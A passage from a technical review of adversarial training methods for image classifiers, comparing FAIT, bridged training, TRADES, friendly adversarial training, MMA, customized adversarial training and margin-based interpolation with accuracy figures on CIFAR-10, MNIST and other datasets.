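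Tests with more links allow a similar check on the extra points. With λ fixed at 5, three links gave 86.00% on clean images and 51.10% under AutoAttack. Two links with λ = 3 did better on both, at 86.36% and 51.70%. Five links with λ = 5 gave 87.23% and 49.60%, while two links with λ = 2 gave 87.85% and 51.30%. After the first split, lowering λ is therefore a better way to gain clean accuracy than adding points.

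### Similar gains without an intermediate point

Wu and colleagues subtract the entropy of the clean output, which is highest when all classes are equally probable, from the TRADES loss. They motivate this with a two-class theorem about images that a model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. If two models make the same predictions but one has higher entropy everywhere, the higher-entropy model's robustness loss is no larger than the other's. For example, the divergence is 0.794 when an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, but only 0.184 when an attack lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4, although the predicted classes are the same in both cases.

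With the entropy term and λ = 21, the model reached 81.23% accuracy on clean images and 49.04% under AutoAttack. At about the same clean accuracy, its robust accuracy was one point higher than that of TRADES, while FAIT's was 1.36 points higher. The entropy term therefore provides roughly three-quarters of FAIT's gain without using intermediate points. At a clean accuracy of about 83.5%, the difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs.

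The benefits of FAIT and the entropy term also seem to overlap. FAIT with the entropy term and λ = 30 scored 81.40% and 49.49%, while FAIT alone at λ = 9 scored 81.37% and 49.40%, so the entropy term added almost nothing. Wu and colleagues present the combination as an improvement over FAIT at λ = 12, which scored 1.1 points lower on clean images.

SCORE, the squared-error variant of TRADES, has a comparable effect. It reached 83.94% on clean images and 49.04% under AutoAttack, slightly better on both than FAIT with the KL divergence at λ = 6. Adding the intermediate point to SCORE and doubling its weight from 4 to 8 raised robust accuracy by 0.44 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Wu and colleagues did not report results for SCORE alone at a larger weight, which might have shown similar changes.

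Kim and colleagues tested an alternative of their own, a weighted average of the PGD-AT and TRADES losses:

$$\eta\,CE(p(x'),y) + (1-\eta)\big[CE(p(x),y) + \lambda\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\big]$$

With η = 0.75, the mixture reached 84.47% accuracy on clean images and 52.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.84% and 52.41% for bridged training. Kim and colleagues consider the difference statistically significant, and both methods' results varied very little between runs. Even so, the mixture closes all but 0.24 points of the 3.5-point gap in AutoAttack accuracy between TRADES and bridged training. On this network, most of the benefit may come from making the model more confident on attacked images, which the label in the PGD-AT term does directly.

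### Larger budgets

The largest differences are on MNIST. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, bridged training and TRADES perform about equally under AutoAttack, with 92.19% and 92.31% accuracy, while PGD-AT reaches 88.64%. At 0.45, PGD-AT predicts the same class for every image and scores 11.35%, the share of ones among the test digits. TRADES classifies 99.42% of clean images correctly but only 0.53% under AutoAttack. Bridged training scores 97.72% on clean images and 76.09% under AutoAttack.

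A difference of 75 points cannot come from noise or the choice of checkpoint, so the bridged loss trains under a recipe under which the other two fail. The other two might still train under a different recipe. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network successfully at 0.4 with a lower learning rate, and did still better with a gradually rising budget. Kim and colleagues did not test either remedy at 0.45. They also did not train TRADES with a cross-entropy attack at that budget, although PGD-AT uses that attack and still collapsed.

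On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255. The cells again give clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget.

| Training at ε = 16/255 | PGD-AT | TRADES | Bridged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, 30 epochs | 72.43 / 24.24 | 70.01 / 14.63 | 77.56 / 25.06 |
| Wide-ResNet, 100 epochs, selected checkpoint | 72.43 / 24.23 | 75.01 / 21.86 | 76.06 / 25.06 |
| Wide-ResNet, 500,000 extra images | 83.36 / 25.54 | 78.20 / 24.96 | 84.07 / 27.70 |
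| ResNet-18 | 69.75 / 23.02 | 68.26 / 18.01 | 77.02 / 21.78 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial weight perturbation | 69.14 / 23.11 | 68.77 / 19.13 | 75.92 / 24.13 |

Bridged training beats TRADES on both measures in every row, by 2.7 to 10.4 points under AutoAttack. Much of the largest gap again comes from the short training schedule, since TRADES gains seven points with the longer one. Against PGD-AT the robust gains are smaller, mostly about one point, but clean accuracy is usually several points higher. On plain ResNet-18, however, bridged training was less robust than PGD-AT at λ = 5. Raising λ to 10 gave 73.17% clean and 23.65% robust accuracy, both higher than PGD-AT, but TRADES was not rerun with a different weight.

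With either extra data or AWP, the lead over TRADES disappeared at 8/255 but remained at 16/255. One possible explanation is that the split mainly helps where the robustness loss is hard to minimise. A simpler one is that a fixed weight of 5 is too large for TRADES at 16/255. Runs with smaller weights would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Other data sets and networks

Gains on harder data sets are small. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 23.98% for bridged training, 23.70% for PGD-AT and 23.28% for TRADES. Bridged training had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, 2.3 points below PGD-AT. After a search over λ and the number of links, bridged training reached 12.53% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 12.03% for TRADES and 11.52% for PGD-AT.

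Wu and colleagues report a larger gain over PGD-AT on CIFAR-100, from 22.79% to 24.79%. They give no result for plain TRADES on that dataset. The nearest comparison is TRADES with AWP, which reached 24.56%. MART reached 24.61%.

Kim and colleagues also trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and attacked the models with budgets larger than the one used in training. When both methods were trained at 0.1, bridged training scored 75.18% at that budget and TRADES scored 74.99%. At 0.15, the scores were 34.84% and 31.22%. When both were trained at 0.2, TRADES was slightly ahead at 0.15 and slightly behind at 0.1 and 0.2.

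FAIT's advantage varies between networks. With the settings that worked best on ResNet-18, FAIT raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.17 points on VGG16 but only by 0.19 on SENet18 and 0.13 on ShuffleNetV2. The entropy term did better than FAIT on the last two. Judging differences this small requires repeated runs with a reported spread, which Wu and colleagues do not give for these networks.

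### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

The most robust models on RobustBench's main leaderboard do not rely on intermediate points. In April 2026, the top-ranked model, from 2024, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. A modified version of the same network scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranked second because an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Neither FAIT nor bridged training is on the list. The entry named Adversarial Interpolation Training, at 36.45%, is a separate 2019 method.

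The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They used the ordinary TRADES loss with λ = 5 and ten attack steps of 2/255. Their recipe stood out for its scale, using 300 million synthetic images and a very large Wide-ResNet. They also averaged the weights during training and softened the labels slightly, which discourages overconfident outputs, much as an entropy term does. The original TRADES model from 2019 scores 53.08% on the same leaderboard. Larger networks, more data and better recipes have therefore raised the TRADES score by over 20 points, compared with about one point from the split.

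Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict accuracy on attacked images will plateau near 90%. People also reach only about 90% on these images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its label no longer fits. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model, and concluded that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. A better loss could be part of that, and Kim and colleagues suggest adding the split to recipes of this kind. However, their lead with extra images was only 0.09 points, which gives little reason to expect much from the split at 8/255.

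Researchers in 2026 have mostly looked elsewhere for improvements. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains on up to 50 million generated images and uses the internal representations of image generators as an extra learning signal. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) puts noise and a smoothing filter in front of the classifier but still trains its wide networks with the TRADES protocol. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model as first on CIFAR-10.

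In November, *DIGN* (2026) used noise to adapt an already robust model and reported 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack with a small Wide-ResNet. A wider version scored 75.68%, 6.4 points below its clean accuracy of 82.09%, compared with a 20-point gap for the leaderboard's top model. Noise can hide the gradients that most of AutoAttack's components follow, so the narrow gap is a reason to test the defence with attacks designed for it before comparing its accuracy with the leaderboard's.

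*Robust Alignment* (2026) gives a more suitable comparison for networks the size of those in the FAIT experiments. On PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, it reports 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack for AWP, and 81.90% and 49.40% for SOVR, a 2023 method. FAIT at λ = 9 matches SOVR's robustness with half a point less clean accuracy, and is less robust than AWP. Wu and colleagues instead found FAIT 0.8 points more robust than TRADES with AWP, which scored 48.62% in their runs. Kim and colleagues got 51.05% from the same combination on the same network. The 2.4-point difference between the two groups' recipes is nearly three times FAIT's lead over plain TRADES.

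## Training on the weaker point alone

FAIT and bridged training keep the PGD adversary x′ in the loss. Several methods published between 2018 and 2020 drop it and train on a milder change to each image. Some stop the attack early, some shrink the change until it barely fools the model, and some begin with a weak attack and strengthen it during training. All make the training task easier, but most were published before AutoAttack became the standard test, and not all hold up under it.

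### Stopping soon after the first mistake

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed TRADES, introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT) in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. FAT runs PGD for at most K steps and checks the model's prediction before each one. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes at most τ more steps and then stops.

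With K = 10 and τ = 1, the attack stops after step 4 if the image first fools the model after step 3, and runs all ten steps if the image never fools the model. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD-AT. Setting τ = 0 leaves an image unchanged if the model already misclassifies it, so FAT trains on the clean image, as ordinary training would.

The rule approximates a search for the mildest change that fools the model with some confidence:

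$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta,\tilde{x},y) - \min_k L(\theta,\tilde{x},k) \ge \rho$$

PGD-AT looks for the highest loss in the box, whereas FAT looks for the lowest loss among the points that the model misclassifies by at least ρ. For cross-entropy, the amount compared with ρ is the top class score minus the true class score, which is the *crossing margin*. FAT never measures this margin, and Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as a stand-in for ρ. However, an extra step may move one image barely over the decision boundary and another far past it.

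The same stopping rule works inside TRADES, where the clean image stays in the loss and the early-stopped image replaces x′ in the robustness loss.

### The cross-over problem

FAT's main motivation is that a full-length attack can push an image much further than is needed to change the prediction. Against a weak model, the first few steps are enough, and the remaining steps push the image deep into the region where the model places ordinary images of another class. Training then has to separate two classes whose examples the model has thoroughly mixed.

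To show this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on clean images from two CIFAR-10 classes, attacked it and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The classes were well separated for clean images, heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, and much less mixed with τ = 0.

The mixing comes from the current model, not the images, which a person would still label correctly. A network warmed up on clean data has almost no robustness, so the plot shows the problem at its worst. The plot supports using weaker attacks early in training, but gives less reason to keep them weak once the model can resist stronger ones.

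### A bound based on the mildest successful attack

Training on the mildest successful change can still control the error under attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{rob}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(\tilde{x}),y)$$

for any non-negative loss ℓ that is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. If some permitted change fools the model, ℓ\* is the lowest loss among such changes plus ρ. Otherwise, it is the highest loss in the box.

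If an image can be attacked successfully, even the mildest successful change has a loss of at least 1, so the image adds at least 1 to the second term. That term alone is therefore a bound, which matters because plain FAT has no loss on clean images. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 meets the condition, since the true class has a probability of at most one half when the prediction is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their bound is tighter than one that uses the highest loss, but this does not show that minimising it gives a better model. The bound also depends on the trainer finding a successful change whenever one exists. If PGD misses it, the image contributes only the loss at a correctly classified point. That loss may be close to zero, so the computed value may no longer bound the error.

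### How the attack strengthens itself

FAT needs no schedule for the strength of its attack. Early in training, one or two PGD steps cause the model to misclassify many images, so it trains on slightly perturbed images. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause a mistake, and the training images become more adversarial.

Zhang and colleagues counted the backward passes that the attack used per image over 100 epochs. PGD-AT always uses K passes, while FAT used fewer, especially with smaller values of τ. FAT's count rose as the model improved during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate fell and the model became noticeably more robust. To benefit from the fewer passes, a program has to remove finished images from the batch, since otherwise the slowest image determines how many passes the whole batch takes.

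The attack gets stronger only on images where the model improves. If one step still fools the model on a difficult image at the end of training, FAT has trained only on weak versions of that image.

### FAT's reported results

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are for one network and the last three are for the other. C&W is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues took the PGD-AT and TRADES figures from earlier papers.

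| Training method and budget | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| FAT, 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| FAT, 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| TRADES with FAT, 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| TRADES with FAT, 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

At 8/255, FAT adds about two points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy nearly unchanged. Doubling the perturbation budget used in training loses that gain but increases robustness. Plain FAT then beats PGD-AT by four points under PGD and nearly two under C&W. With TRADES, the larger budget adds half a point under PGD and nothing under C&W. Clean accuracy is still well below the roughly 95% that ordinary training gives networks of this kind, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce it.

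In separate runs on a small network and ResNet-18, clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps. The later steps of a full attack therefore lowered clean accuracy without measurably improving robustness, at least against the PGD and C&W attacks used in these tests.

FAT also tolerates larger training budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PGD-AT broke down above a budget of about 15/255, while FAT with τ = 0 or 1 stayed robust at much larger budgets. With τ = 3, FAT's robustness declined above about 23/255. The comparison somewhat favors FAT because the step size was a tenth of the budget, so an attack that stops after three steps has used at most 30% of it. A FAT model with a nominal budget of 30/255 may therefore have trained on many images that changed by 9/255 or less. Above about 19/255, both methods did poorly under the C&W attack.

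### Training while the attack is still running

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah used unfinished attacks in two papers, mainly to save time. In *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (2019), they attacked MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers for ten steps and measured accuracy after each one. Even for adversarially trained classifiers, most of the drop in accuracy came within about six steps.

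In 2020, *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* expressed this as the error rate after each step divided by the error rate after all 30. For adversarially trained models, this ratio rose quickly to about 0.8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, then climbed slowly.

The error rates behind these shares include images that the model gets wrong without any attack. A comparable CIFAR-10 model in the same paper misclassified 19% of clean images and 53% of attacked ones, so the share would already be about 0.36 before the first step. The turning point came at step 10 on the first two data sets and step 7 on CIFAR-10, which is when a colour value moving in one direction reaches the edge of the budget. The experiments therefore show that a short attack finds most weaknesses if it can use the whole budget, but they give less evidence about changes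 that stop halfway.

Both papers propose only one attack step per epoch. The trainer saves the perturbed image, attacks it again in the next epoch, and returns to the clean image after a fixed number of epochs. In the 2020 version for CIFAR-10, each step covers half the perturbation budget and training returns to the clean image after ten epochs, so in most epochs the images can already be at the limit of the budget.

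Training on the weaker point alone cut training time on CIFAR-10 by 76% compared with a multi-step attack. Accuracy fell from 80.83% to 77.21% on clean images and from 46.77% to 43.69% under a 20-step attack. The 2019 paper advises against completely replacing the final adversarial images. Neither paper reports results under AutoAttack.

### Fitting the change to each image

A trainer can look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, instead of stopping an attack early. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this search in max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which tries to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary.

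Suppose the loss rises with distance from the clean image, and the model starts to fail at distance d. If training lowers the loss at d, the model no longer fails there, and the decision boundary moves away from the image. If training instead lowers the loss at a fixed distance ε well beyond d, the loss closer to the image can still rise, and the boundary can move inwards. Ding and colleagues prove versions of both claims. They show that training with a fixed ε smaller than d maximises a lower bound on d, while training with a larger ε maximises only an upper bound.

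For each correctly classified image, MMA first runs PGD with a budget saved from the previous epoch. If the attack succeeds, a bisection search shortens the change along a straight line until it only just fools the model, which produces an interpolated adversary. If the attack fails, the search extends the change in the same direction, so the point can lie beyond the PGD result. MMA leaves out boundary points beyond a maximum distance from the clean image, and trains on the clean version of any image the model already gets wrong.

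Training only on boundary points made the loss very flat around each image. This made it harder to find the nearest boundary with PGD, which weakened the training attack. Ding and colleagues therefore gave one third of the weight to clean images, which made the loss steeper again.

On CIFAR-10, they tested each model with repeated PGD attacks and with adversarial images made for 31 other models. MMA with a maximum distance of 32/255 scored 84.36% on clean images and 47.18% at a budget of 8/255. PGD-AT scored 85.14% and 46.47%, and TRADES scored 84.92% and 52.92%. At the larger budget of 16/255, MMA scored 18.91%, well above PGD-AT's 12.33% and slightly above TRADES's 18.23%. MMA's advantage is therefore that it spreads robustness over a range of budgets, rather than being especially robust at the usual 8/255.

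Customized adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives each image its own budget, which starts at zero. It attacks the image with its current budget plus 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and the image keeps the larger budget only if the attack fails. The model trains on the attacked image in both cases, so the search needs no extra computation. The cap is 8/255, which an image can reach after seven failed attacks.

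The method also softens the label as the budget grows. At the maximum budget, it takes about 31% of the label's probability and spreads it randomly over all ten classes. The method needed both changes, because on a VGG network neither the individual budgets nor the softer labels improved robustness much alone.

With both, Cheng and colleagues reported that a Wide-ResNet reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under 20-step PGD, where the best earlier result in their comparison was below 59%. The same model scored only 61.88% under C&W, but a second version, which added a C&W-style term to the training loss, reached 71.67%. That version gained ten points against C&W and none against PGD, which suggests that the defence depends heavily on which attack the tester chooses. The accuracy curve also became quite flat as the test budget grew, although a larger budget should keep lowering accuracy.

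### Raising the attack's strength over time

Curriculum methods set the attack strength for the whole training set. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) starts without an attack and increases the strength, for example by one PGD step, whenever robust accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under the current attack and all weaker ones, so the model cannot advance by losing robustness to earlier attacks. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the method matched PGD-AT's accuracy under 20-step PGD, at 46.06%, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower.

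More steps do not always make an attack stronger, and *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) criticises both this method and FAT for having no quantitative measure of strength. Dynamic adversarial training, from 2019, uses one called the first-order stationary condition:

$$c(x^t) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - (x^t - x)\cdot g$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the current attacked image. The value estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best corner of the box, so a value near zero normally means the attack can't raise the loss much more. The trainer accepts weak attacks with high values at first and requires lower values later.

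*DAC-LoRA* (2025) applies this criterion to robust fine-tuning, where a pretrained model adapts to a new task from only a few examples. For each example, it runs the attack at the lowest strength, then at increasing strengths until the value falls below the threshold for that stage of training. The procedure works with any iterative attack with adjustable strength. However, the value is also zero when the gradient is zero, so an attack stuck on a flat part of the loss can be mistaken for a strong one.

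Another option is to raise the perturbation budget, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues did in their study of the loss landscape. Ding and colleagues had already tried a variant of PGD-AT that raised the budget linearly over 50 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, fixed | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
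| 16/255, raised gradually | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 | 6.54 |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| 24/255, raised gradually | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 |

The gradual increase makes little difference when training at 16/255, but at 24/255 it prevents a run from ending near chance. The resulting model is no more accurate against 24/255 attacks than the one trained without the increase. It is more robust to smaller attacks, however, and has the best result of the four at 16/255.

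### Robust to PGD but not to AutoAttack

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained on weak attacks may resist only weak attacks. Wu and colleagues raised it against FAT when they introduced FAIT. Ye and colleagues tested it in 2024 using a Wide-ResNet-28-5 on fully labelled CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD to AutoAttack |
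|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customized adversarial training | 93.31 | 66.11 | 16.76 | 49.35 |
| MMA | 87.40 | 54.50 | 42.36 | 12.14 |
| TRADES | 82.59 | 55.50 | 50.63 | 4.87 |
| TRADES with FAT | 84.23 | 55.21 | 50.70 | 4.51 |

The ranking under PGD is almost useless here, because customized adversarial training leads by more than ten points but loses three-quarters of its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues used a third-party implementation, so the exact figure may not hold for the original code. But the gap between PGD and C&W in the original paper already suggested the same weakness.

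In this comparison, FAT raises the clean accuracy of TRADES by 1.6 points with no visible loss of robustness. It does not make TRADES more robust, since a difference of 0.07 points is only seven test images. Getting the same gain by lowering the robustness weight would sacrifice more robustness, since lowering it from the usual value of 6 reduced robustness in Wu and colleagues' runs.

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) independently found a consistent result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. On ResNet-18, TRADES with FAT had 49.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.96% clean accuracy, compared with 49.63% and 82.41% for plain TRADES.

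Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to how far the training points cross the decision boundary. Customized adversarial training and MMA use points that only just cross it, which may be enough to teach a model to resist PGD but not stronger attacks. This explanation fits MMA well, because Ding and colleagues had themselves found that training on boundary points flattens the loss and weakens PGD. It doesn't fully explain why FAT avoids the same failure, since FAT also stops near the boundary and doesn't measure how far past it an image has gone. FAT's extra steps may help, and so may running the full-length attack on every image where the model resists it.

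The loss function is probably a larger part of the explanation. The FAT model in the table uses the TRADES loss, which reaches 50.63% without early stopping, while the other two methods use their own losses. The comparison therefore shows that early stopping does not damage TRADES, but not that plain FAT, which has no clean image in its loss, would do equally well.

The softened labels in customized adversarial training are a further problem. Cheng and colleagues observed that models trained with smoothed labels tend to resist PGD better than C&W, which is why they added the second loss. MMA doesn't soften its labels, and its drop is only a quarter as large, so weak training points are unlikely to explain all of the drop in customized adversarial training.

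Training on a full-strength attack does not guarantee a sound defence either. GAIR-AT, a 2021 method, trains on complete PGD adversaries but gives more weight to images on which the attack quickly fools the model. Yang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 67.27% under PGD and 46.41% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 55.19%, well below the PGD result. When an attack without gradients beats one that follows them, the gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples. This is called *gradient masking*, and it makes PGD an unreliable test of the model, whatever points were used in training.

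Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would evaluate plain FAT under AutoAttack, and the other would use MMA's boundary points in the TRADES loss. Ding and colleagues suggested in their original paper that MMA and TRADES could be combined.

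## Choosing the point by how far it crosses the decision boundary

Ye and colleagues proposed margin-based interpolation in 2024 to avoid points that barely cross the decision boundary and points far beyond it. The method moves a point along the line from the clean image x to the PGD adversary x′ until it has crossed the boundary by a chosen amount.

They designed the method for data sets with few labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images keep their labels. A teacher model gives each of the others a *pseudo-label*, a list of class probabilities. They train the teacher with FixMatch, a method for learning from partly labelled data. The teacher classifies 95.08% of clean test images correctly but none under AutoAttack, so the robustness has to come from the second model's training.

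### Measuring the crossing

The crossing margin uses softened probabilities s, which come from dividing the class scores by a temperature of 2 before applying the softmax. For an image with a known label y, the margin is

$$d(x) = \max_k s_k(x) - s_y(x)$$

The margin is zero when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. If the softened probabilities are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

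For an image with a pseudo-label q, Ye and colleagues replace the true class's probability with an average weighted by q:

$$d(x) = \max_k s_k(x) - \sum_j q_j\, s_j(x)$$

If the teacher assigns all its probability to one class, the two formulas give the same result. Otherwise, the margin can be positive even where the model and the teacher assign the highest probability to the same class. For example, the margin is 0.06 when s = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2, 0). The search then chooses a point closer to the clean image, so the attack is weaker when the teacher's label is uncertain.

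The threshold ρ is usually 0.05. With two classes, this corresponds to ordinary probabilities of about 55% for the wrong class and 45% for the right one, so the chosen point is still close to the boundary.

### A three-step search

The stated goal is to find the largest fraction α of the way to x′ at which the margin is at most ρ. The algorithm approximates this fraction by bisection. At each step, it tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and keeps the upper half if the margin there is below ρ, or the lower half otherwise. The table shows three steps for one image with ρ = 0.05, using invented margins.

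| Step | Interval for α | Tested α | Margin | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.03 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

The published algorithm returns the upper end, 0.75. A colour value that the attack moves from 100 to 108 therefore becomes 106.

The margin at 0.75 is more than twice the threshold, and the largest tested fraction within the threshold was 0.625. Rounding up departs from the stated goal, but it ensures that the chosen point crosses by at least ρ whenever any tested point does. If all the tested margins are below ρ, the search returns α = 1, which is x′. If the model already misclassifies the clean image by a wide margin, the search usually returns 1/8, the smallest fraction that three steps allow.

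### The two assumptions behind the search

Ye and colleagues assume that, for most images the model classifies correctly without the attack and incorrectly with it, the margin never decreases from x to x′. They plotted the margin for 20 random training images at epochs 40 and 70, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The margin generally rose, though they accept that there can be exceptions. An exception does little harm, because the bisection still finds a point where the margin reaches ρ, even if it isn't the last such point on the line.

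They also assume that the interpolated point is about as strong as a new PGD attack limited to the same distance from x. Without this assumption, finding the right strength would require a ten-step attack for every candidate budget. To check it, they divided the loss at the interpolated point by the loss after a new attack, and most of the ratios were close to 1. This is useful evidence because an attack's path can bend sharply. However, the check covered all training images, including those with α = 1. For these, it compares two attacks with the same budget, so a ratio near 1 is almost automatic.

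### Mixing the interpolated and full adversaries

The loss keeps the PGD adversary and gives the interpolated point x\* a share β of the robustness loss:

$$CE(p(x), y) + \lambda\big[\beta\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^*)) + (1-\beta)\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\big]$$

For an unlabelled image, the pseudo-label replaces y. Both divergences are measured from the clean output, whereas FAIT and bridged training link the three outputs in a chain. The loss equals the TRADES loss at β = 0 and no longer includes the PGD adversary at β = 1.

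If the attack fails on a labelled image, x\* equals x′ and the loss is the same as in TRADES. If it succeeds, the loss is usually lower. Suppose the correct class's probability is 0.9 at x, 0.45 at x\* and 0.3 at x′. The divergence from the clean prediction is 0.453 at x\* and 0.794 at x′. With β = 0.4 the mixture is 0.658, which is 17% less than the divergence at x′. A smaller robustness weight λ would reduce the penalty on every image, but the mixture reduces it mainly on images where the attack succeeds.

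On CIFAR-10, increasing β raised accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at β = 0.4. Ye and colleagues explain that x\* mostly helps with clean images and PGD, while the stronger x′ helps against AutoAttack. The improvement under PGD as the training attack gets weaker is also a mild form of the problem seen in MMA and customized adversarial training.

Their tests of ρ fit this explanation. At β = 1, a larger threshold improved accuracy under AutoAttack but reduced it on clean images and under PGD, because x\* was the only attacked point in the loss. At β = 0.4, where the loss also included x′, the best starting value was 0.05. The explanation fits less well with their choice of β = 1 for CIFAR-100.

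### A budget that rises and one that overshoots

Ye and colleagues also vary the perturbation budget used to find x′. Their linear schedule raises it from 0 to 8/255 over the first t epochs, then holds it there. Their other schedule, called Curious, temporarily exceeds 8/255 to expose weaknesses in images that resist attacks at the normal budget. With the default CIFAR-10 settings, the budget passes 8/255 at epoch 56, peaks at 10/255 at epoch 70 and then returns to 8/255 for the last 30 epochs.

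With interpolation, a constant budget gave 82.78% accuracy on clean images and 50.90% under AutoAttack. Raising the budget linearly over 50, 60 or 70 epochs increased clean accuracy to between 83.71% and 84.52% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to between 50.51% and 50.70%. Overshooting to 10/255 gave AutoAttack accuracies of 50.49%, 51.00% and 51.21% respectively, so it clearly helped only when the budget peaked at epoch 70. A peak of 12/255 at that epoch gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 51.41%, with 82.42% on clean images.

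Later work also suggests that the value of a rising budget depends on the task. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains detectors of unusual events in video, found no significant improvement from a linear increase. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found large gains when adapting ordinary pretrained models to new tasks. Their schedule starts without attacks so that the model can first learn the task. For a Swin image model trained to recognise cars at 8/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 13.2% to 78.0% and robust accuracy from 5.6% to 23.5%. On dog breeds, which the model could already partly learn at a fixed budget, clean accuracy rose from 46.05% to 60.49% but robust accuracy fell from 11.08% to 8.73%.

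Linear increases remain in use. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) combines one with a separate target budget for each class.

### Results with few labels

Ye and colleagues added interpolation and the overshooting schedule to two existing methods. The first, robust self-training (RST), applies the TRADES loss to both labels and pseudo-labels. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) introduced the second, SRST-AWR, which gives more weight to images that the model classifies well when clean and badly when attacked. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the addition, averaged over three runs.

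| Data set and base method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RST | 82.65 → 83.31 | 50.68 → 51.21 |
| CIFAR-10, SRST-AWR | 84.21 → 84.61 | 51.67 → 52.00 |
| SVHN, RST | 91.07 → 91.40 | 49.12 → 49.83 |
| SVHN, SRST-AWR | 90.98 → 93.68 | 45.00 → 53.21 |
| CIFAR-100, RST | 50.60 → 50.65 | 26.18 → 26.39 |
| CIFAR-100, SRST-AWR | 53.45 → 53.99 | 25.10 → 25.79 |

Most gains under AutoAttack are between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The 8.2-point gain on SVHN is much less certain than it looks, because the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.16 points across runs. The baseline also trained for 200 epochs, while the new method trained for 120 with a different learning-rate schedule.

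The extra computation is small. The search needs three forward passes per image, or four on CIFAR-100, and the loss needs one more training pass on x\*. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 3.06 minutes instead of 2.89 with RST. Across all six comparisons, epoch time increased by 5% to 9%.

### What interpolation adds by itself

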